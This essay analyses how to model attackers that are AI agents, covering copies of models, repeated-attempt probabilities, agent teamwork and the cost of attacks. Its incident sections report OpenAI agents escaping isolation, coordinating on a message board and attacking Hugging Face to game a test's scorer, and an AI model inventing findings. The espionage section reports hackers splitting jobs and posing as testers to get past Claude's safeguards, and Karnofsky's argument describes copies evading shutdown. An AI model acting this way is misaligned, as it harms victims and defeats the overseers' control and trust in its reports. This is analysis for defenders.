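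Comparing the model with a worker cannot fill this gap. Companies employ people who are capable of serious sabotage. To prevent it, they rely on references, colleagues, audits, the threat of prison and long experience of how employees behave, rather than on incompetence. An AI that matches a senior engineer's skill does not come with any of these protections. And if the engineer is the top of the scale, a test can show that the AI has surpassed the engineer but not by how much.

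An argument from inability therefore holds only for a limited time, and faster progress shortens that time. If developers would need two years to reach a dangerous ability at the old pace, they would need one year at double the pace. METR's October review covered models from July. If METR's November estimate is right, by October Anthropic had made about as much further progress on well-specified tasks as it would once have made in six months.

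## What changes when the adversary can be copied?

Comparing an AI with an employee or a hired hacker treats it as one worker, but anyone who can run one copy of a model can run as many as their computers allow. The bounding argument assumes that the AI gets no more attempts than the human team did. Copies could break that assumption by trying the same attack many times, and they could also divide one large job among themselves, as a team does. Either way, the danger is not simply proportional to the number of copies.

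### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes, argued that AI could be a danger to civilisation through numbers alone. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers build an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that a person working remotely could do.
2. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it.
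3. The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
4. If those copies worked together against people, they could win even if none of them was cleverer than a human expert.

That many copies would outnumber Google's staff by more than a thousand to one and equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The figure relies on Cotra's earlier forecast of what a human-level AI would cost to train and run, and Karnofsky assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036.

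Karnofsky argued that the copies could avoid being switched off by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by hiding what they were doing on a company's own machines. This is plausible for a population that is already large and well organised, but less so for one that has to organise while people are watching. Karnofsky also assumed that the copies would cooperate, so the argument describes what that many copies could do if they did.

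Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls a similar idea a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in about 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks such a country might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. He thought AI this powerful could be one or two years away, or much further.

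One published estimate was that GPT-4's developer could run about 300,000 copies of it in parallel, each producing ten words a second. Companies have actually run fewer. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once in one set of tests, and in September it put about 10,000 on a single mathematical problem. These were allocations to particular jobs, so OpenAI's computers could probably have run more. Even 10,000 is ten times the headcount of RAND's largest attacker.

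The number of copies also means little without their speed. According to OpenAI's figures, the agents working on the mathematical problem wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or roughly 40 tokens a second each. The same chips could have run more agents if each had written more slowly.

### Many attempts at one target

The calculation for a series of failed expert attempts also works for copies of a model. If *N* copies each try once to break into a network, with an independent chance *p* of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one gets in is therefore

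1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 300 copies has a 1% chance of breaking in, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. This is a problem for a company that relies on expert testing, because a 1% chance of success per attempt is still plausible after experts have failed 300 times, and an attacker with 300 copies would then probably get in.

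The formula depends on the copies being independent, but copies of one model have the same training and the same gaps, so their failures are correlated. If the only way in requires an idea that the model never produces, every copy will fail.

An average success rate can hide differences between networks. Suppose a model attacks 100 networks once each and gets into one. An analyst would estimate *p* at 1%, but that could mean that the model has a 1% chance of getting into each network, or that it would always get into one and never into the others. The table shows how much the difference matters to a company that doesn't know which kind of network it has.

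| Copies attacking one network | Every network gives each copy a 1% chance | One network in ten gives each copy a 10% chance, the rest none | One network in 100 always falls, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proved the general result for models that answer the same question many times. The simple formula is exact only if every target is equally difficult. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and the true chance of success levels off at the share of targets on which the model can ever succeed.

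Correlation protects a single target against repeated attempts, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of break-ins across an economy. An attacker who sends one copy against each of 1,000 companies can expect about ten break-ins in all three cases, because the expected number depends only on the average chance of success.

Researchers often express correlation as an "effective number" of attempts, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two attempts. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.1, even a million attempts count as only ten. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on making a model's attempts more varied, uses the formula as a rough guide to repeated tries. As Bay and Yearick point out, the formula limits how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's accuracy, but the chance of at least one success follows different rules, so an attacker isn't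 bound by the same limit. Suppose success rates vary between networks according to a beta distribution, with an average of 1% and a ρ of 0.1. Then 300 copies would have about a 28% chance of getting into a given network, while the effective number would suggest only 9%.

### Do copies share blind spots?

Most of the direct measurements come from tasks other than hacking. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same answers ten times and found that the ten ratings carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings. Even for the model whose ratings were least correlated, increasing the number of ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89.

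Using different models helps only partly, because they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found it worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when small models estimated quantities. On the main sets of questions, the correlation between two answers was about 0.9 for the same model and about 0.6 for different models.

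These results give good reason to expect shared blind spots, but they are a poor guide to how large those blind spots are in hacking. A model that misjudges an answer gets no sign that it is wrong, whereas an agent whose attack fails usually gets an error message and can try something else. Two copies that start the same way may therefore go on to try different attacks.

Extra copies seem to matter most when a task is near the limit of what a model can do. On the cyber range The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its first ten attempts. If each new attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker with ten copies would have a 97% chance of at least one success. On another range, Zero Energy, the result depended on which model attacked. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so more copies of it might have added little.

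An attacker can also make copies less alike by giving them different instructions or starting points. *UpSkill* treats this variety as just as important as improving each attempt. A sponsor of human testers has to hire different people to get it, but an attacker with copies can get some of it by editing a prompt.

More attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked. Bay and Yearick found that as a model makes more attempts, a correct answer becomes more likely to appear among them, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer soon stops improving. On problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts only make that answer more certain to be chosen. A hacker can usually tell when an attack has succeeded, but someone with 300 draft protocols for making a virus would have to test them in a laboratory, which is the slow and expensive part. The repeated-attempts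 formula therefore describes hacking much better than it describes biology.

### Dividing one job

Copies that work together can finish a job sooner, but only up to a point. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. Suppose a job would take one agent one unit of time, and a fraction *s* of it consists of steps that have to happen in order. *N* agents can split the rest, which then takes (1 − s)/N. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

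1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

An attack that takes one agent 100 hours, including 10 hours of steps that have to happen in order, would take ten agents 19 hours, 100 agents 10.9 hours and 1,000 agents 10.1 hours. A thousand agents would therefore be 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million would still be less than ten times as fast.

In a break-in, agents can split up the search for a weak point by each examining a different machine. Moving deeper into the network is harder to divide, because no agent can explore an inner system before one gets through the outer one. The law treats *s* as fixed, but a large group might find a route with fewer steps. The law is also too optimistic because it assumes that agents can coordinate without overhead.

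*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions. But every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent on a planning game in which each move depended on earlier ones.

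Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody reviewed their results, and by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work first.

A wealthy attacker would probably lose less from coordination than these figures suggest. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same total computing power, so each member of a team had less than the single agent did. That is the right comparison for a company with a fixed budget, but a wealthy attacker could give every agent as much computing power as the single agent had. The attacker could also run the agents separately wherever teamwork made them worse. The patterns are fairly loose, since the statistical model Kim and colleagues built from them explained only about 37% of the variation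 in performance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers put the teams together in those experiments, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents formed a group on their own. OpenAI had begun running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program by using one particular flaw. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

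On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

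The agents divided the work into what they called "lanes". Some looked for weaknesses, some searched for passwords and others handed out assignments. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. It had taken over from the agent that started the board, which passed on its notes when its token budget was running low. The agents also adopted rules for shared equipment, such as posting "HOLD" to make others wait and "VETO" to block a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages cryptographically.

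METR judged that the group reached some milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Submitting a task ended an agent's run, so a lone agent could not learn from how the automated scorer handled its work. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets volunteered to end their runs by submitting, or gave in to pressure to do so, which few human teams could ask of their members. These agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others afterwards.

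The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. They found a shortcut to the right answers within hours, but assumed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer they had not earned in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents METR examined that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, 89 cited finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 cited helping the other agents. An AI model sorted these reasons, and METR did not have time to check its work in detail.

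In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this work did not improve their scores. About 95% of the agents ran on the same unreleased research model. They had drawn the same wrong conclusion from a published paper about the test, and newcomers then picked it up from the message board. Using 700 agents made the attack much larger but did not correct a mistake they all shared.

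Coordination often failed as well. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. OpenAI wrote that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another raised a similar objection but went ahead after a fellow agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline.

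Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR could not establish why. The attack faded, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, including two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

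An important weakness of METR's account of the teamwork is that it relies on analysis by AI agents, because there was far too much material for three people to read. METR warns that the agents may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

### Which human team did it resemble?

The group does not match any level of RAND's scale. Its 700 attackers put it close to the 1,000 people of OC5, but its attack lasted only days, like that of the lone amateur in OC1. Hours of work are a fairer measure. Hundreds of agents began to join on the morning of 11 July, and most had stopped by 1:30 the next morning. Even if all 700 had worked throughout, they would have put in about 14,000 hours. By that measure, the attack falls between OC3, where ten professionals working full-time for four months would put in about 6,400 hours, and OC4, where 100 people working for a year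 would put in about 180,000.

However, an hour of an agent's work is not the same as an hour of a person's. An agent may do more in the time, but many of these agents were repeating what others had already done. The agents also had no spies, bribed insiders or access prepared in advance, all of which matter at the top of RAND's scale.

The group was organised more like an online crowd than an intelligence service. Nobody selected the members. Newcomers read the board, chose an area of work and started, and coordinators had authority only because others followed them. But human crowds usually contain people with varied backgrounds and opinions, and they take time to gather. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board joined the attack, most of them within hours. A threat model could describe the group as being as large as a state operation and organised like a crowd, but with the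 range of ideas of a much smaller team.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI's technical report on the incident advised organisations to stop assuming that the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers will constrain a sophisticated operation. The attack supports the advice about attention, since hundreds of agents followed many leads at once. It gives weaker support to the advice about coordination, because the agents had many coordination problems.

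### Ten thousand agents with people in charge

Seven weeks later, OpenAI used a much larger group of agents for a purpose it had chosen. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents proved that it can. About 10,000 of them worked at once and sent 2.7 million messages, and they had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

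People directed the work at several points. They told some groups of agents to try to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others to try to prove that flows can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. They also encouraged groups to try different approaches, used an AI tool to collect each group's best ideas, and passed those ideas on to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents.

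Some of the central ideas came from outside OpenAI. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that the agents used. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it started working on the problem because of a rumour, but that its researchers and agents did not see Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work.

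The 10,000 agents worked about 880,000 hours in total, which is nearly 500 working years for one person. The problem may not have needed that many. Nobody ran it again with 1,000 agents to see how much longer they would take, and many of the 10,000 may have added nothing. After the search, turning the proof into a form that a computer could check, and checking it, took another 17 hours. More agents searching for the proof would not have shortened this step, so it set a minimum on the total time, as Amdahl's law would predict.

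The two groups used different models, and a proof is a very different task from a break-in, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of good management. Still, OpenAI's researchers supplied two things that the agents attacking Hugging Face in July lacked. They made different groups pursue different ideas, which reduces the risk that every copy fails for the same reason. They also had a reliable way to tell whether the work had succeeded. The agents in July did not, and they spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist.

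A criminal group could supply both, since it could assign its agents to different routes into a network and would know when one of them got in. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the mathematical project cost "millions of dollars", which is within the $10 million budget of RAND's 100-person attacker. The Hugging Face attack is therefore better read as an example of what badly directed copies can do than as an estimate of the most that 700 copies could achieve.

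## What changes when skilled work is cheap, fast and tireless?

Almost anyone can pay for one agent, even though few attackers could pay for 10,000. This puts organisations at risk if they have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce. A hacker who could take over a dentist's network in a week could spend that week on a bank instead, so the dentist's security never had to be very good. An attacker who can start another agent for a few hundred dollars can go after both.

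### When does an attack pay?

An attacker who wants money should go ahead when

p × V > C

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the attacker would gain and *C* is what the attempt costs. Dividing both sides by *p* shows that the target has to be worth more than C/p. The table applies the rule to a human team's operation and a single agent run, using invented figures.

| | Human operation | Agent run |
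|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $20,000 | $200 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 10% |
| Target must be worth more than | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Attempts that $1 million buys | 50 | 5,000 |
| Expected break-ins for $1 million | 10 | 500 |

The agent is half as likely to succeed, yet it can profitably attack targets worth a fiftieth as much. Its $200 cost is realistic, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network for a median of $168 and one version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour. The $1 million is the most that RAND's team of ten hackers could spend.

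The rule leaves out punishment, which could matter more than the price of computing. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance of arrest, and the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid being arrested. That risk adds $10,000 to the cost of each attempt, whether a human team or an agent carries it out. The human team then needs a target worth more than $150,000 and the agent needs one worth more than $102,000, which removes most of the agent's advantage. Cheap agents therefore give the most help to attackers the police can't arrest.

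It also leaves out the work that follows a break-in. Somebody has to sell the stolen data or negotiate the ransom, and a gang with 500 break-ins might not have enough people to do that for all of them. Some attackers don't want money. A spy agency may pay far more for a document than any criminal could sell it for, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a test.

### What used to hold attackers back

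In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* sorted attackers by skill and resources, from highly capable states down to novices with little money. The agency expected AI to help the novices most with phishing and other ways of tricking people, though they were starting from a low base.

By November 2026, the NCSC was putting more weight on attackers' time. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an AI agent can find in minutes.

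The UK cyber agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI agents used tools that ordinary attackers already had. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of the weaknesses, including default passwords and login details that programmers had published by mistake. An agent tries every weakness it finds, reads the error message when an attempt fails, and adjusts. A human attacker could do the same, but would rarely have thought an ordinary company worth such tedious work.

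Skill still limited who could attack. In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier contrasts members of the L0pht group, who understood the systems they broke into, with "script kiddies", who ran tools written by others. As those tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew, and Schneier argues that AI is now increasing it dramatically. Agents thus lower *C* for people who could already hack and raise *p* from almost nothing for people who couldn't.

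### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers who were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

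The hackers had built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and passed the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked innocent by itself. The hackers also posed as employees of security companies testing a client's defences.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. It carried out several operations a second at its busiest. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of what to steal.

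In one example from the report, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and getting in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the task. At that rate, one person could supervise about 20 attacks at once, provided the attacks didn't all need attention at the same moment.

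Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything it reported. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In the cost rule, the checking raises *C* by adding skilled human time, its most expensive ingredient.

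Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report for giving them nothing they could check. It contains no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could look for in their own records. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic turned patterns of activity into a share of the work. An agent that scans a thousand machines has done a lot by volume, but the person who chose the target may have contributed more to the result, so the 80–90% figure is best read as one company's rough estimate.

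Anthropic concluded that attackers with the right set-up could now use AI to do "the work of entire teams of experienced hackers". The campaign supports this claim about the amount of work AI can do. It is weaker evidence that AI can match such teams' expertise, because the attackers relied on ordinary open-source tools and most of the targets kept them out. Anthropic also suggested that less experienced groups might now be able to do the same, but the campaign can't confirm this because the group behind it was well resourced and professional.

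### The attacks of 2026

Better evidence on less experienced groups came a year later from ARTEX, an open-source hacking platform released in July 2026 for authorised security tests. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents pursue it with whichever AI model the user has connected. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had been misusing it since at least August, and it let people with very little technical skill attack many targets at once. Its developer withdrew it in October, but copies were already circulating.

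Attackers seem to have chosen their models partly on price. Analysts who examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, which showed no visible resistance to requests framed as security testing. These attackers were not using the most capable models available, but some still succeeded.

In one campaign, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another affected customers of ConnectWise, which sells cloud backup. The FBI's alert says this attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts, but the version that Hays Post reprinted in *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, so it is safer to read the figure as the number of accounts targeted than the number breached.

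The European Commission confirmed in November that attackers had used a publicly available AI tool against it. The Commission did not name the tool, but POLITICO identified it as ARTEX. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the attack disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical claims, for more than ten days. Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole.

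ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked a group it calls Vapor Panda to an October campaign that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. It also reports that Switzerland's cyber security agency confirmed five attacks involving AI agents. People still choose the targets and supervise the agents, but 200 organisations is nearly seven times as many as the Chinese group had attacked a year earlier.

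### Buying endurance

A human hacker gets tired, but an agent can keep working until it runs out of tokens, and the attacker can buy more. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short hacking tasks but allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. In The Last Ones, AISI tracks how many of the 32 steps a model completes as it uses more tokens. AISI found that results would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and that recent models benefit most from extra tokens.

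The effect also appears on single tasks. GPT-5.5 failed at least some attempts at one of AISI's longest tasks under the small budget, but solved it every time without that limit.

Using more tokens raises the cost of an attack as well as its chance of success, so the extra spending may not be worthwhile. Suppose that doubling the budget from $200 to $400 raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%. The second $200 adds only two percentage points, so it is worth spending only if the target is worth more than $10,000. Even then, the attacker would do better to spend it on a new target of similar value, where it would buy a 10% chance. Small organisations should therefore expect many short attacks, while an unusually valuable one should expect agents to keep going for much longer.

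### Losing track between stages

In a long attack, an agent must also keep track of what it has found. Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that agents often fail at this. Markovic (2026) summarises the review in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. Agents could handle single stages of an attack, but between stages they lost track of login details, open sessions and routes through the network. They used outdated information, or took output that looked right as proof that an action had worked. They also passed these errors on to other agents.

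PentestEval, one benchmark in the review, reported a 31% success rate across a whole attack. Small failure rates compound quickly over a long sequence. An agent that gets through each of seven stages 85% of the time, without retries, completes all seven only 32% of the time. At 95% per stage, it would complete them 70% of the time. Errors that carry over from one stage to the next lower the real success rate further, although an agent that notices a failure and tries again can do better.

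Better software around the model can help a great deal. The research system Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the strongest system it was compared with did so in 3. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) explains one way to make agents last longer. In its mathematical model of an attack, a single long session gradually loses the evidence it has collected. Splitting the work among short-lived agents that each pass on a summary multiplies the usable length of the attack by the ratio of raw evidence to summary. If each summary is a tenth as long as the evidence, the attack can go on ten times as long.

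This assumes the summary keeps what matters. A summary that records a password but not the machine it belongs to would recreate the fault the reviewers found. Still, attackers already work this way. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had Claude keep structured files of every service, password and flaw it found, so that it could resume an attack after several days.

The review has little on the newest models, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in November 2026. That model took over Zero Energy in every run, so it must have kept track of what it needed through hours of work. But Zero Energy was a small network, and an agent would have much more to keep track of in a large company. Developers seem to be steadily reducing forgetfulness in their models, so a defender would be unwise to count on it for long.

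### Hours against days

Some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to holding powerful access rights in under three hours, according to the FBI. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reports that the Commission detected a cyberattack against it on 22 October and confirmed the attack on 26 October. These times aren't quite comparable, because the three hours come from the fastest attacks the FBI knew about, and the four days measure how long one organisation took to be sure of what had happened, not how long it took to react.

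Defense depends on someone noticing the attack and stopping it before it succeeds. Agents are currently easy to notice because they send large numbers of requests and touch everything they find, but an alarm does little good if nobody is there to respond. A company whose security staff go home at five and return at nine leaves its network unwatched for 16 hours a night and 64 hours over a weekend. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed slightly less than 16 hours for Zero Energy.

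The FBI therefore wants organisations to automate the first response. In its December notice, it advised them to let software immediately cancel stolen login details and isolate affected machines, and to have staff review the decision afterwards, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). The NCSC similarly wants organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours rather than days, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports.

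### Who gains more?

Defenders can buy the same cheap labour as attackers. A company can pay for an AI agent to attack the company's network before a criminal does, and can give the agent information an outsider would lack. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the NCSC, describes how AI could help defenders harden systems and detect threats. Software makers can gain even more, because one repair protects every customer who installs it. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and warns that attackers can use such discoveries too.

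Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers would still gain more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives the reasons. Automated systems do well with clear signals, and an attacker's agent gets one when an attack works, but a defender's agent often has no way to tell that it has succeeded. Failure also harms the defender more, because a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, while a failed attack may do the attacker no harm. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

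That conflicts less than it seems to with the FBI's advice to act first and review later, because defensive actions differ in how much damage a mistake would do. Software can safely disconnect one laptop, since somebody can reconnect it an hour later, but shutting down a payroll system by mistake could do more damage. The NCSC suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The Commission's experience shows why this is necessary, since it took several services offline as a precaution and some of the disruption may have come from the defence rather than the attack.

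The evidence on attacks is mixed. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. It gave no totals, and some of the attackers may have switched from older tools, so attacks overall may have risen less than AI-assisted ones. The timing still fits Chismon's forecast. It also fits the cost rule, because cheap, easily available frameworks had just arrived.

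Patches also protect only the organisations that install them, and the newly profitable targets are likely to be those that don't. A bank has staff to apply a patch within hours, but the dentist may have an old server that nobody has updated in years. The most useful defences for such organisations are routine, such as disconnecting whatever doesn't need to be on the internet. The NCSC said that good basic practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In one of the FBI's cases, ordinary security software on individual machines blocked the agents when they tried to move deeper into the network.

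That reassurance applies to the attacks of autumn 2026, which mostly used cheap models against old weaknesses. The NCSC expects models with published weights to match the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027. It also said it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could already break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's basic standards. Once anyone can download a model that matches Astra, a small organisation will have to withstand a far better attacker than those now willing to spend a few hundred dollars on attacking it.

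## How else could the adversary be defined?

When a few hundred dollars can buy an attack that once took a professional weeks, the number of people behind an attack is a poor guide to its strength. Cryptographers, who design the mathematical methods that keep data secret, have long described an attacker by how much computation it can do instead of how many people it has.

### Counting operations

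A cipher has a security level of 128 bits when the best known attack on it needs about 2^128 operations, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker with a billion computers, each doing a trillion operations a second, would need about 11 billion years to carry out the attack. With a thousand times as many computers it would still take 11 million years, so the designer hardly has to worry about how many copies of the attacker there are.

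An attacker may also be able to cheat without breaking the cipher, by interfering with the messages two computers exchange to prove who they are. In 1983 the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls the whole network. This attacker can read, block, alter and replay every message and send forged ones, but cannot decrypt anything without the right key. Analysts then search, often with software, for any sequence of these moves that reveals a secret. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found such a sequence in a well-known protocol from 1978.

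These methods work because cryptographers can specify what counts as success, which moves the attacker has and how much effort each move takes. Nobody can do that for a company network. An intruder might call the help desk, bribe a cleaner or use a configuration error like the one AISI missed in Zero Energy, and no single unit measures the effort for all three. In biology, the goal may be clear, but whether cells grow depends on materials and manual skill, which can't be measured in computing operations.

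### The best attack anyone has found

A security level depends on the best *known* attack, so it also depends on who has looked for attacks. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so its security level is partly a bound based on what human teams have achieved. In 2026, the search for attacks began to include AI models.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Aumasson writes in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that the attack cut the estimated security of one version, HAWK-512, from its 128-bit target to at most 108 bits, and speculatively to as few as 81. The table uses the same imaginary billion computers for each figure.

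| Security level | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 billion years |
| 108 bits | 3.2 × 10^32 | 10,000 years |
| 81 bits | 2.4 × 10^24 | 40 minutes |

Nobody has a billion such computers, and Aumasson calls the attack impractical. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not regard these as an immediate threat to the public, but they moved up their schedule for replacing their own affected systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

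*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes a less alarming finding, an AI-discovered attack on newer encryption standards that would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

AI can overturn a cryptographic bound, but cryptographers can usually calculate how far off it was. HAWK-512 lost at least 20 bits of security, which cut the computation needed for the best attack by a factor of about a million. When AI models took over the Zero Energy network, AISI had no comparable scale for measuring how much weaker the network was than its builders had believed.

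The mathematics also covers only part of a system. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents look for flaws in published cryptographic designs and then reviewed what they found. Eight designs failed, all of them one level above the mathematical assumption they relied on. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, that let the sender open it to show any message. The underlying mathematical problem was still hard, but the attacker didn't have to solve it. A company network has many more layers where such flaws can occur.

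### An attacker with a budget

The closest equivalent for AI is to define an attacker by computing budget, number of attempts, access and time. A threat model might allow the attacker any commercially available model with its safeguards removed, $10,000 of computing, one week, and a network connection but no login details. Testers would then run the strongest such model until the money or time ran out, and record how often it broke in.

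This definition accounts for copies, because the budget limits how many attempts the attacker can make. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 59 attempts. Another laboratory could also repeat the test, which would be much harder if it depended on ten particular hackers.

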